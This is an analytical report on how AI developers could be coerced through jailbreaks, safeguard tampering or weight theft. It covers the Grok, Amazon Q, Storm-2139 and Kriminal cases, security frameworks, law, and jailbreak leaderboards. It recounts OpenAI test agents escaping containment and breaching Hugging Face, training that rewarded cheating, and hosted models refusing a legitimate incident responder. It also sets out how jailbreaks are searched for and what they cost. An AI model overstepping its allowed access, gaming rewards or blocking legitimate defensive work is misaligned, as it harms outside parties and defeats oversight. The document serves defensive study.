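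Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacting Hugging Face.

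OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test but advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had taken control of a shared software service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

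ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* argued that the models reached Hugging Face only because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this. The instructions and software that surround its models in normal use could make them over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same test, and its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But these are preliminary results from a company assessing its own products. OpenAI also blames other causes, including impossible tasks and training that had rewarded some forms of cheating. The isolated environment, which was supposed to work whether or not the models refused anything, also failed.

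METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out an outside review. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of OpenAI's response.

The case shows that a capable model with reduced safeguards can harm an uninvolved company within days, although nobody broke into OpenAI to reduce the safeguards and the models were not told to attack Hugging Face. It also suggests that an intruder who reached a system where a developer already runs its strongest models without their usual safeguards would have far fewer protections left to defeat.

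OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### The models that refused to help

Safeguards also hindered the defence. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The responders first tried leading commercial models, but these blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have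 taken days.

The commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Hugging Face's later account, as reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It isn't clear whether the responders were stopped by an older safeguard or by the classifier Anthropic had added to Fable 5 about two weeks earlier.

Stricter safeguards would cause more refusals like these, but Hugging Face did not argue that hosted models should have no safeguards. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted cyber defenders. Admission before the attack might have saved time.

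### How the cases compare

| Case | Access | Time to detection | Harm | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Ability to change the system prompt | Probably two days at most | Unwanted political replies | None known |
| Amazon Q | Access token with too many permissions | About six days after release | None known, because the code did not run | None known |
| Storm-2139 | Customers' stolen credentials | Not public | Sexual images made without consent | None known |
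| Kriminal | Resold access to Grok | Not public | Criminal services on sale, but no documented victims | None known |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's own test | Under five days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Stolen credentials, code and internal data | None, and no outside attacker |

In at least two cases, outsiders exposed the problem before the responsible company did. Researchers alerted Amazon, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its models were involved. A developer that takes a week to notice such a failure gives an attacker time to prepare a demand. But the attacker can't count on that time, because a customer, researcher or victim may reveal the problem first.

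Amazon released a clean version within a day of learning about the tampering. This fits the earlier conclusion that tampering gives little leverage if the developer can reverse it quickly. Someone who resells access is harder to stop. Kriminal rents its models, web hosting and payment service from different companies, and ThreatDown points out that each company sees only its own part of the operation. If one supplier closes its account, Kriminal can look for another.

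These comparisons probably make tampering seem easier to detect than it is. Grok's altered prompt produced strange public replies, and Amazon's altered code was in a public repository. A subtle change that made a model slightly more willing to help with something dangerous might have gone unnoticed and never appeared in the table.

### Why criminals might prefer resale

Someone who can get past a model's safeguards could sell that access or threaten the developer with it. Selling has several advantages over extortion. The seller doesn't have to contact a company that has lawyers, investigators and logs of the seller's activity. Buyers can test the access immediately, but a developer can't verify that an extortionist will stay silent after being paid. The seller also needs only some potential buyers to pay, while an extortionist depends on a single developer, which may be fixing the flaw during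 the negotiation.

But resale may not earn much. Kriminal claims to have had more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the advertised price of about 10 cents each, those messages would bring in only about $1,840. Subscriptions could bring in more, because customers pay for them even if they don't use all their messages. If every claimed user bought the cheapest plan, Kriminal would take in about $30,000 a month before paying its suppliers, but the free plan and the low number of messages suggest that its real income is much lower. Storm-2139 may have had better profit margins, since it sold access to other people's accounts.

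Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller makes $20,000 a month from a jailbreak that works for six months, or $120,000 in total. Demanding $6 million from the developer would bring in more on average if the chance of payment was above 2%. If resale brought in $2,000 in total, the chance would only have to be above one in 3,000. These figures leave out the risk of prison, which is probably higher for extortion. Resale is therefore the better choice only if the developer is very unlikely to pay or an extortionist is much more likely than a seller to be caught.

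Extortion with ransomware can pay extremely well. Rapid7 estimates, according to longform.social, that between July 2025 and March 2026 the Qilin gang made $193 million and The Gentlemen, the gang that listed NVIDIA on its site, made $52 million. The estimates are based on average ransoms and payment rates, not the gangs' accounts. They are also a poor guide to what a jailbreak would earn, because a ransomware gang can stop a victim from working and repeat the attack on hundreds of others, while only a few companies run frontier models.

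Payment records would help settle the question. Kriminal takes cryptocurrency through a payment company whose records could show how many customers Kriminal really had, and Microsoft's lawsuit may reveal what Storm-2139 earned. Researchers would also need to know how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone starts selling it. Developers would have to disclose, at least in confidence to a regulator or insurer, how many demands they had received and how many they had paid. Many demands and few payments would suggest that criminals have good reason to prefer resale. If developers had received almost no demands, criminals might not have tried extortion yet.

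## Precautions that developers and security experts describe

A developer can weaken a threat by making it harder for an attacker to gain the ability to carry it out, or by making that ability less useful as leverage. For example, requiring two people to approve every change to a classifier makes tampering harder, and a developer that can undo a bad change within an hour has little reason to pay a ransom. Developers present most of their precautions as protection against misuse or theft, so how much these help against coercion depends on the attacker's method.

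### Against bypass

Very few of the requests a popular model receives are dangerous, which makes screening them difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are real attempts to get dangerous help. A classifier that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will flag 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a slower, more accurate classifier rechecks the flagged requests, keeping 95% of the dangerous ones and clearing 99% of the harmless ones, about 90 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones remain, few enough for staff to investigate. Anthropic's two-stage system for Fable 5.1 presumably works on the same principle. The drawback is that each extra stage misses a few more attacks.

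The Frontier Model Forum explains that a developer can make a classifier by giving a general language model a short instruction or by training a model for the task. The instruction takes little time to write, but a general model usually costs more to run on each request than a specially trained one. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the main model, so part of the defence is new and lightly tested at every release.

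Human reviewers can judge some of the cases that classifiers can't sort reliably. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees look at flagged content when the automated system's confidence is too low. Human review is slow, and it means strangers may read what a customer wrote.

A request that looks harmless alone can look suspicious alongside a month of requests from the same account. The forum suggests watching for suspicious patterns of use and logins from unexpected places, and keeping logs so that staff can later find what the classifiers missed. Someone who searched for a jailbreak through an ordinary account has probably left records of failed attempts, and investigators know roughly what to look for once a demand arrives. These records are much less useful if the attacker used stolen accounts or if a customer keeps the logs on its own servers.

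Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, and they let a developer offer its riskiest features only to people it has vetted. SC Media reported that OpenAI planned such a programme, with "enhanced capabilities" for customers who work in cyber defence. This keeps the strongest abilities away from most attackers but makes each vetted account more valuable to steal. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers require vetted users to follow good security practices. It also points out that users who handle classified or sensitive information may need access without detailed monitoring. If so, some of the accounts with the fewest safeguards will also be the least monitored.

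Developers can also release a new model in stages, for example to a few closely monitored partners, then to verified businesses and researchers, and finally to the public. A jailbreak found in the first stage gives an extortionist little leverage, because few people can use the model yet and the developer loses little by withdrawing it.

Bug bounties let people who find a flaw sell it lawfully. They probably do little to tempt a committed criminal, but they may matter to someone who hasn't decided what to do with a finding. A bounty can be smaller than a possible ransom, because the finder gets it without risking prison, but it has to look fair. The $6,500 that OpenAI paid for a route to its private code may not have looked fair. In November 2026, OpenAI announced improvements to its bounty programme and said that researchers from an outside security firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models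 to attack its defences.

Patching a jailbreak quickly shortens the time it works, which matters more to an extortionist than to someone who needs it only once. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who keep correcting for jailbreaks can end up with a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

### Against tampering

Developers publish much less about how they stop people from changing safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging as protections for unreleased model weights, but doesn't state whether a single employee could change a system prompt or a classifier's threshold. The precautions in this part are standard in security engineering, but how far AI developers apply them to safeguards is mostly unknown.

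Two-person approval means nobody can make a sensitive change alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 engineers can adjust a classifier, and that each has a 1% chance per year of turning against the company or losing control of an account. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 40%. If a change needs two of them, at least two such failures are required, and the chance of that is about 9%. Also cutting the group to ten people lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

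These figures assume that the failures are independent, which is optimistic. One phishing campaign could deceive two engineers, and a busy colleague may approve changes without checking them. An administrator who controls the approval system might also add an accomplice to the list of approvers. Separation of duties addresses this by requiring that different people write a change, approve it, release it and decide who may do each of these.

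Such rules work only if software enforces them. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt, and someone got around it. In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) recommends enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply.

Signed configurations make it harder for an intruder to change settings after they are approved. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The machines that run the model load a settings file only if it has a valid signature, so an intruder who can write to those machines but doesn't have the key can't make new settings take effect. RAND also recommends frequently comparing running systems with a "gold image", a copy that the company knows to be good.

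A signature shows where a file came from, but it doesn't show that anyone read the file. In the Amazon Q case, the release process packaged the planted instruction automatically. If that process had signed everything it built, the malicious version would have carried a valid signature. Signing helps here only if the system can't sign anything until people have approved it.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the developer also has to store copies somewhere the intruder can't reach. With a reliable log, a developer facing an extortion attempt could check for itself whether anyone had altered the safeguards, so a bluff would be less likely to work.

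Staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches. The developer first applies new settings to a small share of traffic, sends test requests that the safeguards should block, and widens the release only if the safeguards block them. This should catch a classifier that someone has switched off, but it is less likely to catch a change that affects only a few kinds of request.

Rollback means keeping the last good version of the safeguards ready to restore quickly. In the earlier example, altered safeguards cost the developer $2 million a day. Restoring them in an hour instead of three days would cut the loss from $6 million to about $83,000. The developer would still have to find the intruder.

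OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls for each stage of a model's life. According to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop models in its research systems from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast, but the figure applies to research systems, and stopping a model is easier than restoring its safeguards while customers keep using it.

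Precautions against tampering with safeguards can interfere with precautions against bypassing them. A developer that has just confirmed a serious jailbreak wants to change its classifiers at once, but two-person approval and a staged release both delay the change. One solution is to let a single engineer make the safeguards stricter but require two to loosen them. But an intruder with one engineer's account could then make the classifiers block nearly everything and demand money to stop.

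### Against copying

When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Such limits can slow theft because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If the weights take up two terabytes and the systems can send out no more than one megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the entire connection and nobody noticed.

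Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were an extremely useful precaution that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Part of the difficulty is that a busy service legitimately sends out a lot of data, and researchers have reasons to move weights between machines.

Isolation means keeping the weights in a few places that hardly anything else can reach. In a simple version, the developer stores them only on certain servers, and staff work with them through software that lets them query the weights but not copy them. A stronger version is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it, so someone who controls the machine can't read the weights. Many of RAND's experts independently recommended this as the next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't yet ready for routine use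 with large models. The strictest version disconnects the weights from every outside network, which isn't fully possible for a model that serves customers over the internet.

OpenAI's framework lists encryption, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restrictions on outgoing connections. The company tightened its research systems after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a design in which compromising a single program or service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also describes fewer standing privileges, which are permissions that staff and programs hold even when they don't need them. These changes should make theft and tampering harder.

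Most safeguards don't survive the theft of a model, but developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that even a stolen model hasn't learned it. The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about how well this works, because much of that knowledge is also needed for medicine and cyber defence, and a model may infer the missing material from harmless sources. Removing knowledge after training is even less reliable, since a small amount of further training can sometimes restore it.

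Defences outside the company can also reduce the value of a stolen or jailbroken model. The forum gives the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If those defences improve, a threat to release a model becomes less frightening, even if the developer never recovers the model from the thief.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the most common reference for how well a developer should protect its weights. It relies on expert judgement because few thefts of weights are publicly known. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They defined five kinds of attacker and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, most of which had already worked against real targets. They also included some new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and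 some secret ones that several experts vouched for.

Next, they asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. The published scores are not strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Finally, the researchers assigned protective measures to levels, generally placing a measure against a particular method at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method.

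| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Scale of one operation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No set number |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No set number |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Two |
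| 4 | Leading state hackers in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Four |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Eight |

Insiders have much smaller budgets than the gangs in the same row, but they start with access.

Level 3 matters most for extortion, since it is the first that should stop gangs and disgruntled employees. Security assessments reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended only level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. RAND warns that level 2 doesn't account for insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level.

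Extortion is one of the 38 methods. An attacker might threaten an employee to get the weights, then use the weights to threaten the company. RAND's benchmark doesn't add proactive protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material until level 5. That seems late, given that Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, a criminal gang of the kind that level 3 should stop, already threatens executives and their families.

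The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and differed over details of level 3. They disagreed much more about whether states could be stopped. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable countries. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. The lower levels are therefore better supported than the upper ones, but even their measures rest on informed opinion about what should work, because RAND did not test them on a real developer.

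Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the method to research insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights. Their list omits some entries from the earlier one and adds others, six of them specific to insights. An insight may fit into a few sentences, so someone can carry it out in their head or reveal it in conversation. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much without meaning to.

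Amateurs could use some of the 44 methods, such as exploiting exposed credentials, badly configured systems and the free software that AI companies build on. This fits the public cases, in which Storm-2139 used exposed credentials and the theft from Mercor followed malicious code in a free tool. For many attacks, a developer would therefore gain more from taking basic precautions thoroughly than from adding an exotic one.

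### Whether protection against theft also prevents tampering

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It leaves out integrity (protection from unauthorised changes), although RAND considers this important too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with integrity only where it overlaps with keeping insights secret. A developer could therefore meet every requirement of level 3 and still let a single engineer switch off a classifier.

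Such a developer's safeguards would probably be harder to tamper with than most companies'. Multi-party approval, monitoring of insiders, checks on suppliers and comparison with a gold image all make it harder to change a system as well as to copy from it. RAND's level 4 also includes hardware protection for monitoring logs, which makes it harder for an intruder to hide a change. Keeping attackers away from the weights prevents them from substituting a version that lacks refusal training.

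Measures specific to weights help much less against these attacks. A limit on outgoing data hinders a thief, who has to get terabytes out of the company, but it wouldn't detect someone loosening a classifier, which may require changing only a few bytes. Encrypting the weights doesn't protect the settings around them, which are the difference between Fable and Mythos.

Model weights rarely change after release, and some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. But developers adjust classifiers and system prompts constantly, sometimes within hours of a report, so more people need access and the company has less time to check each change. A developer that applied the rules for weights to its safeguards might be unable to patch jailbreaks quickly.

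A separate security rating for safeguards would help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already accept that a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, and a third rating could cover the systems that screen requests. This rating would have to measure different things, such as how many people could loosen a safeguard on their own, how soon the developer would notice the change, and how long it would take to restore the original. RAND's two reports contain most of what such a rating would need, but neither sets one out.

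### Costs to staff and customers

OpenAI's August 2026 account is unusually specific about the delays its precautions caused and the computing power they used. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and many research tasks had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI made these changes mainly because its own models might attack other systems, so not all of the delays and computing power should be attributed to protection against coercion.

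Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels for insights, 4 and 5, to require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues will make slower progress, and some will leave. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, including whether they would help much.

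Some precautions also burden customers. Stricter classifiers block more harmless work, as the responders at Hugging Face discovered, and identity checks require people to hand over personal information that someone may later steal. Two-person approval, signed settings and rollback take some staff time, but customers would hardly notice them. A developer worried about coercion could adopt these measures before making its classifiers stricter.

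### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet those duties.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status in December 2026 |
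|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar thresholds, after amendments | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Between two and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

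Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply, but they can miss a capable model whose developer trained it efficiently. OpenAI points out that its *Preparedness Framework*, unlike the document it wrote for these laws, doesn't depend on such thresholds.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". This covers tampering with the weights, and therefore with refusal training, but doesn't clearly cover classifiers or system prompts. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers who sign the Act's code of practice must also plan for criminals and insiders, much as RAND's security level 3 does.

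Under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, is a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose weights had been stolen and who had received a ransom demand might therefore have nothing to report to the state yet. The New York legislature originally passed a broader definition that included serious failures of the controls on who can modify a model, if those failures raised the risk of critical harm. Later amendments largely replaced it with California's wording.

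The EU code comes closer to covering extortion. Developers that have signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about the breach. Serious tampering by an intruder would probably count as well. A demand based on a jailbreak probably wouldn't count unless someone had already suffered serious harm, because the attacker may have used only an ordinary account.

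A duty to report thefts to a regulator also weakens a thief's bargaining position, because the developer can't pay for complete secrecy. But the penalty for not reporting has to be large enough to deter developers from hiding a theft. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the losses in the earlier examples. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for a large developer could easily exceed the ransom.

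Most of these reports will stay confidential. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents reported to it. The law allows but doesn't require developers to report thefts or tampering that hurt no one. If they do, the summary could give the first official indication of how often such incidents happen.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything the public knows about these precautions comes from the companies that use them. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and the headings in its list of security measures closely follow those in the EU code. The framework shows that OpenAI knows which measures the code includes, but readers can't tell from it whether the approval system is working or whether an engineer can bypass it.

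The company has outside auditors and testers. Its framework mentions penetration tests and certification under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Such audits can confirm that a company follows a sensible process, but they don't usually include an attempt to loosen an AI model's safeguards from the inside, and the detailed results stay private.

Precautions do not always work as described. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past several controls and left their test environment. People who had read about those controls in June would have had little reason to expect this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, acknowledges that the models got past the intended boundaries "despite existing controls".

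Companies can also change their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from May 2025 tied specific safeguards, including a security standard called ASL-3, to specific capabilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and described it as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It provides for external review of those reports, which is an improvement for outsiders. But Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, so anyone who wants to hold the company to a commitment first has to check that the current version still includes it.

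At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes safety cases, which would present the full argument and evidence that a risk is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star". For now, outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

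Developers have good reason to keep some details of their security secret, because a full description would help attackers. But a developer could publish how many people can loosen its classifiers on their own, and how long its staff took to notice and reverse an unauthorised change in their last drill. Neither number would help an attacker much unless it was very high.

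## Experiments that measure how hard safeguards are to break

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a developer's model, but outsiders can't inspect the developer's approval system, so researchers have tested bypass much more than tampering or theft. Their results seem to conflict. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit in Berkeley, tried 1,500 different attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that British government testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of their tests of GPT-5.6.

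Both results can be correct, because the testers had different skills and information and measured success differently. Their experiments are relevant to the first step of coercion, breaking the safeguards. They also give some idea of how rare the ability to do this is, which affects how much an attacker's silence is worth.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, so none could change in response to a model's answers.

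The researchers tested the attacks on requests for dangerous help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The full set had 72 requests per domain, half of them technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed and half more general but plainly harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have been impractical, so the researchers began with eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on 24 new ones, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

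| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since both kinds of attack did well in the same domains. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any one model, so a criminal who concentrated on a single developer could presumably do better.

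The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable's outer defences blocked every one before the model produced an answer. Gemini's blocked nearly all the biology requests but almost none of the others, and Grok's were also strictest on biology. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Gemini or Grok, which suggests that their developers could protect the other domains by extending the same filters. Refusals by the model itself can also protect a domain. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, although its outer filters let through most requests about chemistry and explosives, which the model then refused.

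The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Three automated graders classified each answer as a success or failure, and the researchers checked the results against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, but they missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The graders checked answers for specific, relevant and usable detail but not for accuracy, so the counts measure how often the safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would have gained.

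Newer models are not always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses that the expert found in Grok 4.3. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or for their successors, which it tested two weeks later.

FAR.AI's July edition is too early to cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, but FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, which sells security products, include some later models and rank Grok 4.7 third, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Grok's safeguards may have improved a lot since July, but F5's ranking can't confirm this because it uses a different test and doesn't measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

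### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. So the whole random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak but doesn't know in advance which attack will work, so Timm and colleagues estimate in an appendix what an attacker would spend, on average, to find and confirm the first one. Their hypothetical attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If an attack succeeds on at least half, the attacker extends the trial to 103 requests to check that it is reliable, and stops at the first attack that passes. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many trials it takes to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%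 of the time.

The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × r

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the short trial, N is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both trials. The last term, r, is at least 1 and raises the estimate if the successful attacks closely resemble each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the short trial, and one attack in 50 passes both. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack and tries 50 attacks, which takes 875 attempts and costs about $44. If r is 2, the estimate doubles to about $88. Without the short trial, the attacker would make 103 attempts per attack, and the estimate, with r still at 2, would be $515.

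By this method, finding the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak.

The adjustment for similar attacks is debatable. Someone who draws attacks at random from a fixed pool will find the first success just as quickly whether or not the successful attacks resemble each other. Similarity matters more afterwards, because a developer might block ten similar jailbreaks with one repair, whereas an extortionist with ten unrelated jailbreaks could reveal one as proof and keep nine in reserve.

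The choice of method can also change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, with a simple average cost of $24 to break its safeguards. In the appendix, hacking is instead the most expensive of the four domains in which the search broke Grok, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest. The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this, since it found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology and required success in only one domain. The ranking of the four models is much more dependable, because it stayed the same whenever the researchers varied the assumptions behind their estimate.

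These figures cover only the price of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk of losing accounts or being caught.

### What 1,000 failures can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean that none exists. Suppose each random attack has the same chance, p, of being universal. The chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when

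p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an attack had more than about a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 tries in a row would all fail less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. Researchers who see no success in 1,000 tries can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%, but they can't tell whether it is 0.2% or zero. In a pool of 100 million possible attacks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

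A test of this size can easily miss rarer weaknesses. If one attack in 1,000 worked, the test would still have a 37% chance of finding no successful attack. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate from 0.3% to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attacks with no successes.

FAR.AI uses the same rule to put a minimum on the cost of breaking the two stronger models. It assumes that the success rate is right at the limit and calculates that the search would then cost about $14,200. This minimum applies to the average attacker, but at a success rate of 0.3%, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 35 attacks. The report gives the same minimum for Fable, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the four models presumably don't cost the same to query. The figure therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular model.

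The limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool. It doesn't cover the expert's 500 attacks, which one person chose on purpose, or an attacker who learns from each failure. A model's answers can give such an attacker hints, which can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. For example, a lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, so someone guessing at random will probably need thousands of tries. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, 40 tries would always be enough.

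Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later edition because searching against a live model is expensive, though they acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included adaptive attacks. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three AI models rechecked every apparent success. Fable and Opus resisted most attacks and almost completely withstood fixed disguises for a request. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. The ten categories presumably included some that Anthropic guards less heavily than weapons and hacking, so these successes don't prove that a universal jailbreak for dangerous requests was achievable.

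### Timed tests by government experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 attacks on the same model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's changes may have helped, but AISI's experts could also adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI's could not.

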